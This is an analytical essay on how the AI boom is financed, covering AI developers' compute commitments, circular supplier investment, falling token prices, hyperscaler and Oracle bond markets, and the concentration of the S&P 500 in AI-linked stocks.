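A non-cancelable contract guarantees revenue only if the customer can pay. Spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic's contracts would cost $67 billion a year, about as much as its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI's would cost $73 billion a year, nearly one and a half times its annualized revenue. Both companies therefore need to keep growing quickly just to meet their existing commitments. If either couldn't pay, its suppliers would probably renegotiate, because they would receive even less if it went bankrupt.

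### When a supplier funds its own customer

Circular financing is most direct when a supplier buys shares in its own customer. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI.

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which then spends the $10 billion on the cloud company's computing. The cloud company reports $10 billion of new revenue. Its operating cash flow and free cash flow also rise, because neither subtracts the share purchase. But the company has received no outside money, only shares in exchange for $10 billion of computing.

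A supplier could profit from investing in an AI developer that is also its customer. Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investments in the third quarter of 2025 alone. But if the developer failed, the supplier would lose the value of its shares and a large customer at the same time, and would be left with data centers it had built for that customer.

Circular funding distorts revenue most when the customer can't pay from its own sales. Anthropic's sales covered about 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter, so very little of what it paid Amazon and Google that quarter needed to come from investors. OpenAI spent twice what it took in, so it relied far more on investors' money. The objection about circular funding is therefore much stronger for Oracle's and Microsoft's backlogs than for recent growth at AWS.

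It could become stronger for Amazon too. Anthropic has committed to future payments far larger than its current bills, and it would need outside money to make them if its sales stopped growing.

### Costly tokens and cheaper models

AI developers charge businesses by the token, a unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. An agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, can use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. In July, Chase's *AI use is exploding. So are the bills* (2026) reported that the top 1% of users consumed more than 600 times as many tokens as the median user. It cited an estimated cost of up to $730 a month per software engineer, or up to $3.65 million a month for a company with 5,000 engineers.

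Several of J.P. Morgan's teams saw these bills as a threat to revenue. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's Asian outlook warned that token costs could force businesses to ration staff access to AI. Cembalest's June paper said companies might switch to cheaper open models, The Decoder reported. Developers of open models publish the trained model, so any cloud company can run it and compete on price. According to Chase, the best Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched the world's best model from four months earlier and cost over 80% less to use than the current leader.

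Customers started to economize. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the average price American businesses paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September, according to the spending platform Ramp. The most advanced models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. The top 1% of spenders, who supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

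Chase had reported in July that token prices were up more than 60% since December. The two figures come from different measures and periods. Both are averages of what customers pay, so they fall when customers move to a cheaper model, even if no developer changes its prices.

However, the switch was mostly to cheaper American models. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open or Chinese models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, which made it cheaper than some Chinese models. Open models can therefore reduce American developers' revenue even if few businesses use them, because the developers lower prices to compete.

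Falling prices are normal in this industry. Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* cites an estimate by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold each year. Costs fall because developers train small models to imitate large ones, chips become more efficient, and software reuses stored results instead of computing them again. A developer's margin doesn't suffer if its prices fall only as much as its costs. A price cut made to keep a customer is more worrying, because the developer's computing bill stays the same.

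PitchBook (2026) argues that buyers are mistaken to choose AI models by the lowest price. In its test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed a typical business task for $2.56, while the cheapest model cost $5.83 once PitchBook included the human time spent on failures. This is a good reason to expect demand for expensive models on difficult work, but they could still lose revenue from easy work to cheap models, which rarely fail at it.

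Usage has so far grown fast enough to outweigh the price cuts. If the price falls 41%, customers need to buy 69% more tokens to keep revenue the same. Amazon says that on Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models from many developers, token volume grew nearly 17-fold in a year and Fortune 500 companies' spending grew nearly sevenfold. If all customers' spending grew at the same rate, revenue rose nearly sevenfold even though the average price fell by about 59%.

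Businesses also plan to spend more. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget by April, but that finance chiefs plan to spend an average of about $2,000 per employee on AI this year, roughly 50% more than last year. That suggests most companies are trying to get more from their tokens rather than giving up on AI.

Cheap open models hurt AI developers more directly than they hurt cloud companies. A business that switches from Claude to an open model still needs chips to run it, and AWS sells open models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai alongside Claude. Lower prices may increase demand for computing, because they make more uses of AI worth paying for.

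But the cloud companies have built much of their new capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need good margins to pay for it. If open models took most of the profit out of AI, the chips might stay in use while the companies that had agreed to rent them ran short of money. The chips' owners would then have to find new customers at market rates. Companies like CoreWeave, which have no advertising or retail business to support them, would be in the most trouble. Roytburg reported that Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds financing such companies could be vulnerable if token prices fall.

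## What it means to say credit markets are holding

If investors thought many of those bonds would default, they would demand much higher yields or stop buying. In June 2026 they were doing neither. Stephen Dulake's remark that very little had happened in credit markets was accurate at the time. JPMorgan's forecast of $4.1 trillion of debt assumes that investors will keep buying for years.

### Signs of a healthy or failing market

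A large bond sale usually takes about a day. Banks suggest a spread, and investors place orders. The total amount they ask for is called the order book. If there are more than enough orders, the banks narrow the spread. A borrower usually has to offer a slightly higher yield on a new bond than on its existing bonds, and this extra yield grows when buyers are reluctant. After the sale, investors trade the bond among themselves. If its spread widens, its price falls and the original buyers lose money, which makes them warier of the next sale.

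| Measure | Sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Order book | Orders barely cover the amount for sale | Investors may ask for more than they want because they expect to receive only part of it |
| Extra yield on a new bond | The borrower has to offer much more than its old bonds yield | The old bonds may already have fallen in price |
| Spread after the sale | It keeps widening | It leaves out any rise in government bond yields |
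| Credit rating | Downgrades, especially to junk | Rating agencies often act after investors do |
| Share of a bond index | A few borrowers make up much of the market | The share depends on which companies the analyst counts |

Lenders can charge more without refusing to lend. If a hyperscaler borrows $10 billion at a spread 0.2 percentage points wider than before, it pays an extra $20 million a year, which is too little to stop it from building. The market closes to a borrower when investors won't buy its bonds at any yield it can afford. The borrower then has to withdraw the sale, pledge collateral, borrow for a shorter period or spend less. Markets often close to weak companies while strong ones can still borrow.

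Wider spreads can help keep a market open, because they may bring back buyers who held back when spreads were tight. Kevin SigRist, who runs North Carolina's $143 billion pension fund, held less of this debt than the index because spreads on long bonds were "very, very tight", according to the Miami Herald's *JPMorgan sounds the alarm on the runaway cost of AI*.

### The Nvidia and SpaceX sales

Hamid's team had counted more than $300 billion of AI and data center bonds since November, which was good evidence that investors were willing to lend. 金融界 reported that data centers were the biggest reason total bond sales came close to a record early in the year.

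Nvidia's bond sale on 15 June, the day before Hamid's note, was the most striking example. The company planned to borrow $20 billion but increased the amount to $25 billion after orders reached about $85 billion, according to Profit's *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (2026). It hadn't sold bonds for five years. The new bonds mature between 2028 and 2056 and pay between 4.25% and 5.625%, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Prices $25B Multi-Tranche Senior Notes Offering*, which lists J.P. Morgan among the banks that ran the sale. The spread on the longest bonds narrowed from 0.9 to 0.65 percentage points as orders came in. The banks didn't even hold the usual calls with investors, according to *Nvidia joins AI borrowing frenzy with $25 million bond sale* (2026), whose headline misstates the amount.

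But Nvidia is an easy company to lend to. Analysts expected it to generate more than $200 billion of free cash flow in its financial year, so it could repay the whole $25 billion with about six weeks of that cash flow. It also receives much of the money that the hyperscalers are borrowing, so its popularity with lenders is weak evidence that lenders favor the hyperscalers too.

SpaceX, a harder test of the credit market, also sold $25 billion of bonds in June and drew nearly $89 billion of orders, slightly more than Nvidia. Yet its free cash flow in 2025 was about minus $14 billion and its rating was only BBB, according to Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit*. Its bonds then traded badly over the summer. A large order book shows that investors want a bond at the offered price on the day of the sale, but some of them may be hoping to sell it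 quickly at a profit.

### Spreads widen in the summer

By early August, investors had become more reluctant. Erica Spear and her colleagues at JPMorgan reported that Amazon's recent bonds had also traded weakly, according to 金融界. After the market absorbed about $75 billion of additional bonds in June and July, some hyperscalers' spreads were at one point about 15 basis points (0.15 percentage points) wider. Spreads had narrowed somewhat in the week before the report.

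For the companies, 15 basis points is a small cost, $37.5 million a year on $25 billion of bonds. It matters more to investors who already own the bonds. A 30-year bond paying 5.625% loses about 2.2% of its value if its yield rises by 15 basis points. At a spread of 0.65 percentage points, that loss equals more than three years of the extra income the bond pays over a Treasury.

JPMorgan and the rating agency S&P explained the wider spreads differently. Spear's team thought investors were worried much more about how many more bonds were coming than about whether the companies could repay. Ma (2026) reported in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* that S&P thought buyers were "growing leery of quickly rising leverage". The partial recovery in spreads fits JPMorgan's explanation a little better, since a worry about repayment would probably have lasted longer. But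 the explanations overlap, because a company that keeps selling bonds faster than its earnings grow will eventually become a riskier borrower.

Investors were also demanding better terms. JPMorgan acknowledged this in another August report, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). It said spreads had widened sharply on indices of bonds from high-performance computing companies, for both high-grade and junk borrowers. Structured products backed by data centers held up better. JPMorgan called the episode an orderly repricing.

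"Orderly" seems a fair word for the strongest companies. Alphabet, for example, kept borrowing heavily in the third quarter, and Dulake's June forecast of a modest widening proved right for most hyperscalers. The word fits specialist computing companies less well, because they can't easily fall back on another business when borrowing becomes expensive.

### How much the hyperscalers borrowed

In June, JPMorgan expected hyperscalers to sell $150 billion of bonds in the United States and $100 billion abroad in 2026. J.P. Morgan Asset Management also forecast a total of $250 billion. In August, Spear's team forecast $317 billion, which looks like a 27% increase in two months.

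Most of that increase probably comes from the forecasts covering different debt. The August report mentions about $85 billion of data center project debt. It forecasts $540 billion of bonds from all technology, media and telecom companies, including $317 billion from hyperscalers and $146 billion from other technology companies. The remaining $77 billion is less than the project debt, so the project debt is probably part of the hyperscaler figure. The June forecast may have left it out. The August figure may also cover only bonds sold in the United States, in which case it should be compared with $150 billion.

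The change in the sector's total is a better guide to how much the forecast rose. Spear's team raised its forecast for the whole sector by $90 billion, from $450 billion. Other technology companies accounted for $68 billion of the increase, partly because of Nvidia's sale. That left at most about $22 billion for the hyperscalers, unless the team had cut its forecast for media and telecom companies. Its previous hyperscaler forecast was therefore probably around $295 billion on the August definition.

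Counts of actual sales differ for similar reasons. CIBC Private Wealth counted $159 billion from the hyperscalers in the first five months of 2026, compared with $121 billion in all of 2025. PIMCO's lower figure covers only bonds that qualify for an index. *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports Michael Cembalest's count, which includes Nvidia's debt and debt issued by separate companies when a hyperscaler ultimately backs the lease.

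| Source | Period in 2026 | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMCO | To May | Hyperscalers' index-eligible bonds | $136 billion |
| CIBC Private Wealth | January to May | Hyperscalers | $159 billion |
| S&P | First half | Hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia | $225 billion |
| Cembalest | To early September | Five hyperscalers, Nvidia and lease-backed companies | About $320 billion |
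| JPMorgan, June forecast | Full year | Hyperscalers | $250 billion |
| JPMorgan, August forecast | Full year | Hyperscalers, probably with project debt | $317 billion |
| JPMorgan, November estimate | Full year | All public high-grade AI bonds | $368 billion |

Without Nvidia's $25 billion, Cembalest's count is about $295 billion, so the hyperscalers had nearly reached JPMorgan's August forecast for the full year by early September. Goldman Sachs expected debt sales to slow sharply toward the end of the year, but companies that had already borrowed so much had less reason to borrow in the autumn. Eastmoney (东方财富网) reported in June that JPMorgan suspected the companies were borrowing early to save their cash in case the economy weakened and borrowing costs jumped. Treasury yields rose over the summer, so this was a sensible precaution.

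### Could they borrow another $1.5 trillion?

JPMorgan published two estimates of how much more the hyperscalers could borrow. In August, its research analysts estimated about $1.7 trillion of high-grade bonds. In September, Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimated about $1.5 trillion for six companies, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元 小摩：债市有能力消化发债潮、科技巨头仍可加杠杆* (2026). Aliaga considered how much debt the companies could support, while the research analysts considered how many bonds investors would hold before worrying that they owned too much of the same few companies.

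Aliaga's estimate is based on the hyperscalers' low ratio of net debt to EBITDA. If their EBITDA were $830 billion, close to their recent operating cash flow, they could add about $1.5 trillion of debt before reaching the ratio of a typical high-grade company. She therefore probably used a method like this one. On those figures, they have about $670 billion of net debt now and could have almost $2.2 trillion.

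Leases use up much of that room. Moody's put the hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet deals at $1.2 trillion and treated them as equivalent to debt, according to Ma. Counting only the leases on unfinished data centers, which have a present value of roughly $510 billion, would reduce the borrowing room from $1.5 trillion to about $1 trillion. Counting the full $1.2 trillion would leave $300 billion. Both adjustments are somewhat harsh because the new sites should bring in earnings that today's EBITDA doesn't include, and because typical high-grade companies have leases too.

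The method also assumes that lenders would be comfortable with hyperscalers carrying as much debt, relative to their size, as the average high-grade company. Microsoft is rated AAA, the top rating, while Alphabet is rated AA+ and Amazon AA, according to *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026). If they borrowed that much, they would probably lose those ratings and pay wider spreads. They may well be able to borrow $1.5 trillion, but probably not all of it at 2026 prices.

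J.P. Morgan Asset Management has also argued that the companies are safe because debt is below 5% of enterprise value (roughly the value of a company's shares plus its net debt) at all but one of them. J.P. Morgan Asset Management is right that shareholders would lose a great deal before lenders lost anything. But the ratio falls when share prices rise, so it won't give much warning if the shares are overpriced.

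The $1.7 trillion estimate depends on how large a share of the bond market investors will accept from a few companies. ANI's account gives no limit on that share, so only a rough test is possible. The six hyperscalers already make up about 5% of the US high-grade index, twice their share two years earlier.

Other figures for AI's weight are higher because they count more companies. Neuberger Berman puts all technology companies at about 10%. In October 2025, JPMorgan's analysts put 75 AI-linked companies at 14%, ahead of US banks at 11.7%, according to Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025). The analysts' list was broad enough to include Apple and the utility Duke Energy.

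Those 75 companies had $1.2 trillion of debt, which implies an index of about $8.6 trillion. The six hyperscalers' 5% would then be about $430 billion. If they added $1.7 trillion and nobody else's debt changed, their share would be:

($0.43 trillion + $1.7 trillion) ÷ ($8.6 trillion + $1.7 trillion) ≈ 21%

Banking has about the same weight in Bloomberg's US corporate index, but that debt is spread across many banks. If the hyperscalers sold 40% of the new bonds abroad, as in JPMorgan's June forecast, their share would be about 15%.

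Many insurers limit how much they lend to any one company. For example, an insurer with a limit of 2% per borrower could put at most 12% of its portfolio into six companies. JPMorgan's analysts said that insurers had not reached their limits and that the summer's wider spreads had another cause. The analysts are well placed to know this, but they may be biased because their bank also sells the bonds.

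Even if the $1.7 trillion estimate is right, sales of high-grade AI bonds would use up that capacity in less than four years at the pace JPMorgan expects for 2027, which is $450 billion a year. By November the bank's strategists thought debt markets were approaching capacity, according to 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the August estimate, because investors may eventually be able to hold another $1.7 trillion but not be able to buy it quickly.

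### Oracle

On 9 July, S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. It gave the rating a stable outlook, meaning S&P didn't expect to change it soon, and Oracle's shares rose 2.7% that day, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). But a week later, bond investors were pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk, according to Stanciuc's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026).

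S&P had raised its forecast of Oracle's annual capex from $60 billion to $95 billion, though much of the matching revenue was still years away. It also called OpenAI a key credit risk because OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue, according to 董, in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe rent on the data centers it had leased to serve OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of their spare capacity themselves, but Oracle has much less use for its own.

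S&P expected Oracle's free cash flow to be about minus $42 billion in the financial year to May 2027, according to Quirke. In the first quarter of that year it was minus $5.4 billion, about half the quarterly average implied by S&P's forecast. That is encouraging, but advance payments from customers may have helped, and Oracle won't receive those payments again.

Oracle could afford a wider spread. An extra two percentage points on $42 billion of new debt would cost $840 million a year, less than 1% of its forecast revenue. A downgrade to junk would be much more serious. Investors who are allowed to hold only high-grade bonds would have to sell, and Oracle would have to borrow in a smaller market. Goldman Sachs expects junk-rated US companies to sell $375 billion of bonds in 2027, according to 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026). Oracle's $42 billion would equal 11% of that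 amount, and almost two-thirds of the $65 billion of leveraged finance that JPMorgan expects for all AI projects and companies that year.

Spear's team continued to recommend Oracle's bonds and said it was willing to be patient. An investor who buys them at spreads close to those on junk bonds will do well if Oracle keeps its high-grade rating. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argued in September that Oracle shouldn't have kept that rating. The two positions are compatible, since a bond can be both risky and cheap.

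For now, lenders are charging Oracle more than its peers but still lending to it, as a working credit market should with a weaker borrower. Several planned data centers depend on Oracle's rent, however, so if Oracle lost access to high-grade investors, the developers of those data centers would suffer too.

### Competition with the US Treasury

AI companies are selling long-term bonds at the same time as the US government. Cembalest calculated that the roughly $320 billion of AI debt included about $303 billion of long-term borrowing, measured in 10-year equivalents. This measure adjusts each bond for how strongly its price reacts to interest rates, so a dollar of 30-year debt counts for more than a dollar of 5-year debt. The $303 billion was about 68% of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing for the year.

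AI companies were selling their own bonds in an amount equal to 68% of the Treasury's borrowing. Tiarsmith's summary wrongly says they were "absorbing" 68% of that borrowing. The comparison leaves out the government's shorter-term borrowing. The $320 billion of bonds they sold equals about 16% of the whole federal deficit of nearly $2 trillion. The 68% figure is more useful for pension funds and life insurers, which need long-term bonds.

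AI borrowers also account for a larger share of the new money investors must supply than of total bond sales. When a bank sells a bond to replace one that is maturing, investors can use the repayment to buy it. Hyperscalers have few maturing bonds, so investors mostly need new money to buy theirs. Goldman expects $2.4 trillion of US high-grade sales in 2027, but only $1.15 trillion after repayments. JPMorgan's forecast of $450 billion of AI bonds is 19% of total sales and, assuming almost none of it replaces old debt, 39% of sales after repayments.

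This could crowd out other borrowers, who would have to offer higher yields to attract the same investors. Homebuyers could also face higher rates, because mortgage rates tend to follow long-term Treasury yields. Ma reported that the Federal Reserve was no longer a big buyer of Treasuries, and that Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the consultancy RSM, thought demand for both kinds of debt was strong but wouldn't stay strong indefinitely.

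Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2008 around the start of September. Investors were worried mainly about inflation and further interest rate increases, according to 金融界. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Inflation, a fragmented world and the next phase of AI* (2026) attributes the year's movements in government yields to oil prices. But its evidence is the correlation between oil prices and the five-year Treasury yield, and heavy sales of AI bonds would be more likely to affect 20- or 30-year yields. AI borrowing has probably pushed up long-term rates somewhat, but nobody has shown that it was a main cause of their rise.

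Aliaga thought the fear of too few buyers was exaggerated and that bond funding could make the AI boom more sustainable. Higher yields attract buyers, but they also raise borrowing costs, and spreads don't measure the part of the increase that comes from Treasury yields. Nvidia's longest bonds pay about 5.6%, of which only 0.65 percentage points is the spread over Treasuries. If Treasury yields rose by one percentage point, $450 billion of new bonds would cost $4.5 billion more a year, even if spreads stayed the same. The summer's 15-basis-point rise in spreads would add only $675 million a year.

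### The outlooks for 2027

In its outlook of 2 December, JPMorgan expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates three times by March, to between 4.5% and 4.75%. The bank remained optimistic about AI but named excessive tightening as the main risk to markets, according to 东方财富网's *摩根大通2027年展望* (2026). It also thought earnings forecasts, share prices and the supply of credit were becoming more closely linked, partly because AI companies were relying more on outside money. In June its strategists had said the hyperscalers could borrow when it suited them.

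J.P. Morgan Wealth Management thought access to money could decide which projects went ahead, and that smaller companies were most at risk. It estimated that customers would need to spend about $2.9 trillion a year on AI in the early 2030s to cover the cost of the data centers expected by the end of 2029. That is more than four times the credit strategists' $650 billion estimate from a year earlier, although the newer estimate explicitly includes running costs and replacing chips after five years. Potential spending was about $3.6 trillion, so even on these fairly hopeful numbers, lenders don't have a large margin for error.

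Goldman expected spreads to widen slightly in 2027 and AI debt to keep diverging from the rest of the market. It advised investors to hold proportionally less technology debt than the index. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at the bank, called 2027 the real stress test, with about $340 billion of bonds coming from hyperscalers and chip companies, excluding data center deals.

JPMorgan also expects the default rate on US leveraged loans to rise from 1.96% in October 2026 to 4.5% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Projects U.S. Leveraged-Loan Default Rate at 4.5% in 2027* (2026). This forecast covers the whole market, and AI and data center companies had only about $5 billion of such loans in August. But losses elsewhere could make lenders less willing to lend to junk-rated AI companies.

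The hyperscalers are unlikely to be among those defaults, and Moody's saw no imminent risk to their high-grade ratings. But J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* says that companies that can keep borrowing may also keep overinvesting "long past the point of adequate returns". Shareholders could then bear the cost of data centers that weren't worth building, even if bondholders received every payment on time.

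## Forty-two companies and the concentration of the stock market

Those shareholders include anyone with money in an S&P 500 index fund. The best-known figure for how much such a fund depends on AI is from Michael Cembalest's June paper, which credits 42 companies with 65% to 80% of the index's returns, profits and capital spending since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The 42 companies earn about a third of the profits of all 500, although the figure makes it sound like most.

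### Shares of the growth, not of the total

The table supporting the claim is in Cembalest's January outlook, which gave the range as 65% to 75%. The first three columns of figures below are his, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Measure | Growth, 42 companies | Growth, rest of the index | The 42's share of the growth | The 42's share of the total, November 2022 | The 42's share of the total, December 2025 |
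|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 190% | 26% | 78% | 33% | 53% |
| Earnings | 153% | 19% | 66% | 19% | 34% |
| Capex and R&D | 68% | 19% | 71% | 41% | 49% |

Cembalest's percentages are shares of the growth in each measure. His "capital spending" includes research and development, so it covers engineers' salaries as well as data centers.

A group's share of profit growth can be much larger than its share of total profits. For example, if the index's profits rise from $100 billion to $150 billion and one group's profits rise from $30 billion to $63 billion, the group supplies 66% of the increase ($33 billion of $50 billion) but only 42% of the new total ($63 billion of $150 billion).

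The real group started smaller. If g is its share of the index's earnings in November 2022, Cembalest's figures require:

1.53g ÷ [1.53g + 0.19 × (1 − g)] = 0.66

This gives a starting share of about 19%. The group's earnings then grew to 2.53 times their old level and the other companies' to 1.19 times, which raised the group's share to about 34%. The same method puts the group at 53% of the index's market value, which fits Cembalest's separate statement that 28 of the companies made up 50%.

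Journalists often confused the companies' share of earnings growth with their share of earnings. The headline of *75% of gains, 80% of profits, 90% of capex* (Lichtenberg, 2025), a Fortune article about an earlier version of the figures, gave 80% as the share of profits, though the article itself correctly described it as the share of earnings growth. Cembalest partly invited the mistake with the cover of his January outlook, which credits the companies with having "generated 65%-75% of S&P 500 earnings, profits and capital spending".

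A group's share of growth can also vary widely. If one group's profits rise by $15 billion and everyone else's fall by $5 billion, the index's profits rise by $10 billion and the group's share of the growth is 150%. MoneyShow's *AI, AI, AI and a handful of other stocks, too* cites Bianco Research's finding that AI stocks supplied 7.6 points of the S&P 500's 8.9% gain in the first five months of 2026. That share, 85%, is so high partly because the other stocks barely moved. Bianco attributed 70% of the increase in market value since ChatGPT's launch to AI stocks, reasonably close to Cembalest's 78%.

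The table also contains some good news for the companies' shareholders. The group's share prices rose 190% while its earnings rose 153%, so the price of a dollar of earnings rose only about 15%. The rise in share prices therefore mostly reflected profits the companies had already earned. Those profits may not last, since many of them come from selling to other companies on the list.

### Who chose the companies

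Cembalest's team at J.P. Morgan Asset Management drew up the list, which has three categories.

| Category | Companies | Share of the index's earnings growth |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI (28) | Chips: AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Micron, Nvidia, NXP, Qualcomm. Cloud and internet: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle. Software: Adobe, Cadence, Palantir, Salesforce, ServiceNow. Security: CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto. Hardware: Apple, Arista, Dell, HP, Super Micro. Others: IBM, Tesla, Uber | 63% |
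| AI utilities (8) | Constellation, Entergy, NextEra, NiSource, NRG, Public Service Enterprise, Southern, Vistra | 1.6% |
| AI capital equipment (6) | Eaton, EMCOR, GE Vernova, Johnson Controls, Quanta, Trane | 1.5% |

The utilities and equipment makers hardly affect the result. It depends on the first category, and especially on its largest members.

Cembalest published an early version in September 2025, almost three years after the starting date, when it was already known which AI stocks had soared. Choosing companies after the fact can make a group look important even if nothing connects its members. If ten companies each earn $10 billion and five of them double their profits by luck, anyone who then picks three of those five can report that 30% of the companies produced 60% of the growth.

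The list certainly reflects some hindsight. GE Vernova wasn't a separate company in November 2022, and Palantir, Dell and Uber weren't yet in the S&P 500. Companies usually join the index after they have grown, so a list drawn from the index's current members will favor companies that have done well.

But Cembalest didn't simply pick the fastest-growing companies. His list includes Intel, which lost nearly $19 billion in 2024. In May 2026, *Home Alone* (Cembalest, 2026) put the median company's earnings growth over the previous year at only 17%. He also left out some obvious beneficiaries, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, which make the machines that chip factories use. He included Cadence, which sells chip-design software, but not its main rival, Synopsys.

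Hindsight has probably raised Cembalest's figures a little, but it didn't create the pattern. Counts that don't use his list give similar results. J.P. Morgan's *3Q25 earnings* reported that analysts expected the technology sectors to contribute 64% of the index's earnings growth in 2025. Sector membership follows a standard classification, so J.P. Morgan couldn't have chosen the companies to fit the pattern. EconoFact's *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?* cites a finding by RBC Wealth Management that seven AI stocks supplied more than half of the index's gains that year.

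The change between his own versions is harder to explain. In September the group accounted for 80% of earnings growth and 90% of growth in capex and R&D, according to Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch*. By January those shares had fallen to 66% and 71%, though the list had barely changed, with one fewer direct AI company and two more equipment makers.

The 90% figure implies that companies outside the group raised their capex and R&D by only about 5% between November 2022 and September 2025. The January table shows a 19% increase. Hundreds of companies are very unlikely to have raised their spending that much in a few months, so Cembalest probably changed his data or his definitions. It is safe to conclude that the group accounted for most of the growth, but the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

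Lichtenberg reported that Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, was using the same percentages in September 2025. Because the figures match exactly, she and Cembalest probably relied on the same calculation, so hers add little independent support.

### Profits of AI companies and profits from AI

Cembalest counts all the profits of each company on the list, including Apple's from iPhones, Amazon's from its online store and Tesla's from cars. The finding therefore doesn't mean that AI produced two-thirds of the growth in profits.

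Nobody outside the companies can work out how much profit AI produced. In January Cembalest could find only one hyperscaler, Microsoft, that disclosed its AI revenue. Even revenue figures wouldn't show the profit, because a company can sell a lot of AI computing at a loss. Nvidia's profits come overwhelmingly from AI and Apple's hardly at all, with Amazon's and Microsoft's somewhere in between.

Gains on shares in OpenAI and Anthropic were another source of profit in 2026, which complicated the count. Companies that own these shares can report a profit when their value rises, even if they sell none of them, and they record it under "other income". Cembalest's June paper put other income at 60% of Alphabet's first-quarter profits, 51% of Amazon's and 27% of Nvidia's, though the category includes other items too.

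These gains distorted the index's overall profit growth. Based on figures from Gupta and Roberts, investment gains at two companies accounted for almost two-fifths of the second-quarter growth in the profits of all 500. The gains are connected to AI, but they depend on what investors will pay for AI developers and would become losses if the developers' valuations fell.

The list also leaves out AI profits earned by other companies, such as banks' fees for arranging data center loans. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that Scott Chronert, a strategist at Citi, could link more than half of the S&P 500 to AI. A definition this broad includes more of the companies that would suffer if the boom ended, but also many that would suffer only slightly.

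### The weight of the largest companies

A simpler measure of concentration, which doesn't require deciding what an AI company is, is the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500's value. A company worth ten times as much as another has ten times the effect on the index. In June the ten largest made up about 40% of its value, compared with 17% in 2015, according to Cembalest. The 17% share was also typical of the mid-1990s.

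Much of the increase came from the Magnificent Seven (Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). They made up about 22% of the index when ChatGPT launched, according to Allspring's *AI at a crossroads* (2026), and 34% on 10 June 2026, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. At their lowest point in 2022, the seven had lost 43% of their value. If that happened again and every other stock stayed the same, the index would fall by about 15%, compared with about 9% at their old weight of 22%.

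The ten largest companies' 40% share of the US stock market is not high by international standards. Cembalest compared the same share across about 50 countries, and the figure was lower only in Japan and India.

The comparison is accurate but only mildly reassuring. Many of the countries in it have small stock markets, where ten companies naturally make up most of the value. It also doesn't account for what the companies do. Britain's ten largest include banks, drugmakers and oil producers, which rarely all have a bad year for the same reason, while most of the largest American companies build AI data centers or supply them.

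American stocks also matter far more to investors elsewhere than those of a small market such as Portugal. In December 2025, four hyperscalers and four chip companies made up about 16% of the value of the world's stock markets. Buying foreign shares diversifies a portfolio less than it might seem, because Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix have strongly influenced the recent gains of emerging markets. An American who buys an emerging-markets fund to reduce exposure to Nvidia will still own a lot of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

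### One company's capex is another's revenue

The 42 companies are also each other's customers. NewEdge Wealth's *Everything to Everyone* divides AI stocks into companies that do the capital spending, such as Amazon and Meta, and companies that receive the money, such as makers of chips, cooling systems and electrical equipment.

An index fund owns both groups, and accounting rules make their combined profits look best while spending is growing. The chipmaker reports its profit on a sale immediately, while the hyperscaler records most of the depreciation later. In the example below, the chipmaker keeps 60% of the price as profit and the hyperscaler writes off its chips evenly over five years. Figures are in billions of dollars and exclude anything the hyperscaler earns from the chips.

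| Year | Spending on chips | Chipmaker's profit | Hyperscaler's depreciation | Effect on combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 12 | +6 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 | −6 |

For three years the purchases raise the two companies' combined profit, even though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. In year 4 the hyperscaler halves its spending, which halves the chipmaker's profit. Depreciation keeps rising because the hyperscaler is still writing off earlier purchases. Combined profit falls by $12 billion from year 3.

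The cut leaves the hyperscaler with more money, so it doesn't destroy $12 billion of cash. If the extra chips would never have paid for themselves, someone who owns both companies is better off. But investors value chipmakers on their expected profits, so the index would probably fall. Shalett told Fortune that it was "not going to be pretty" if AI capex faltered.

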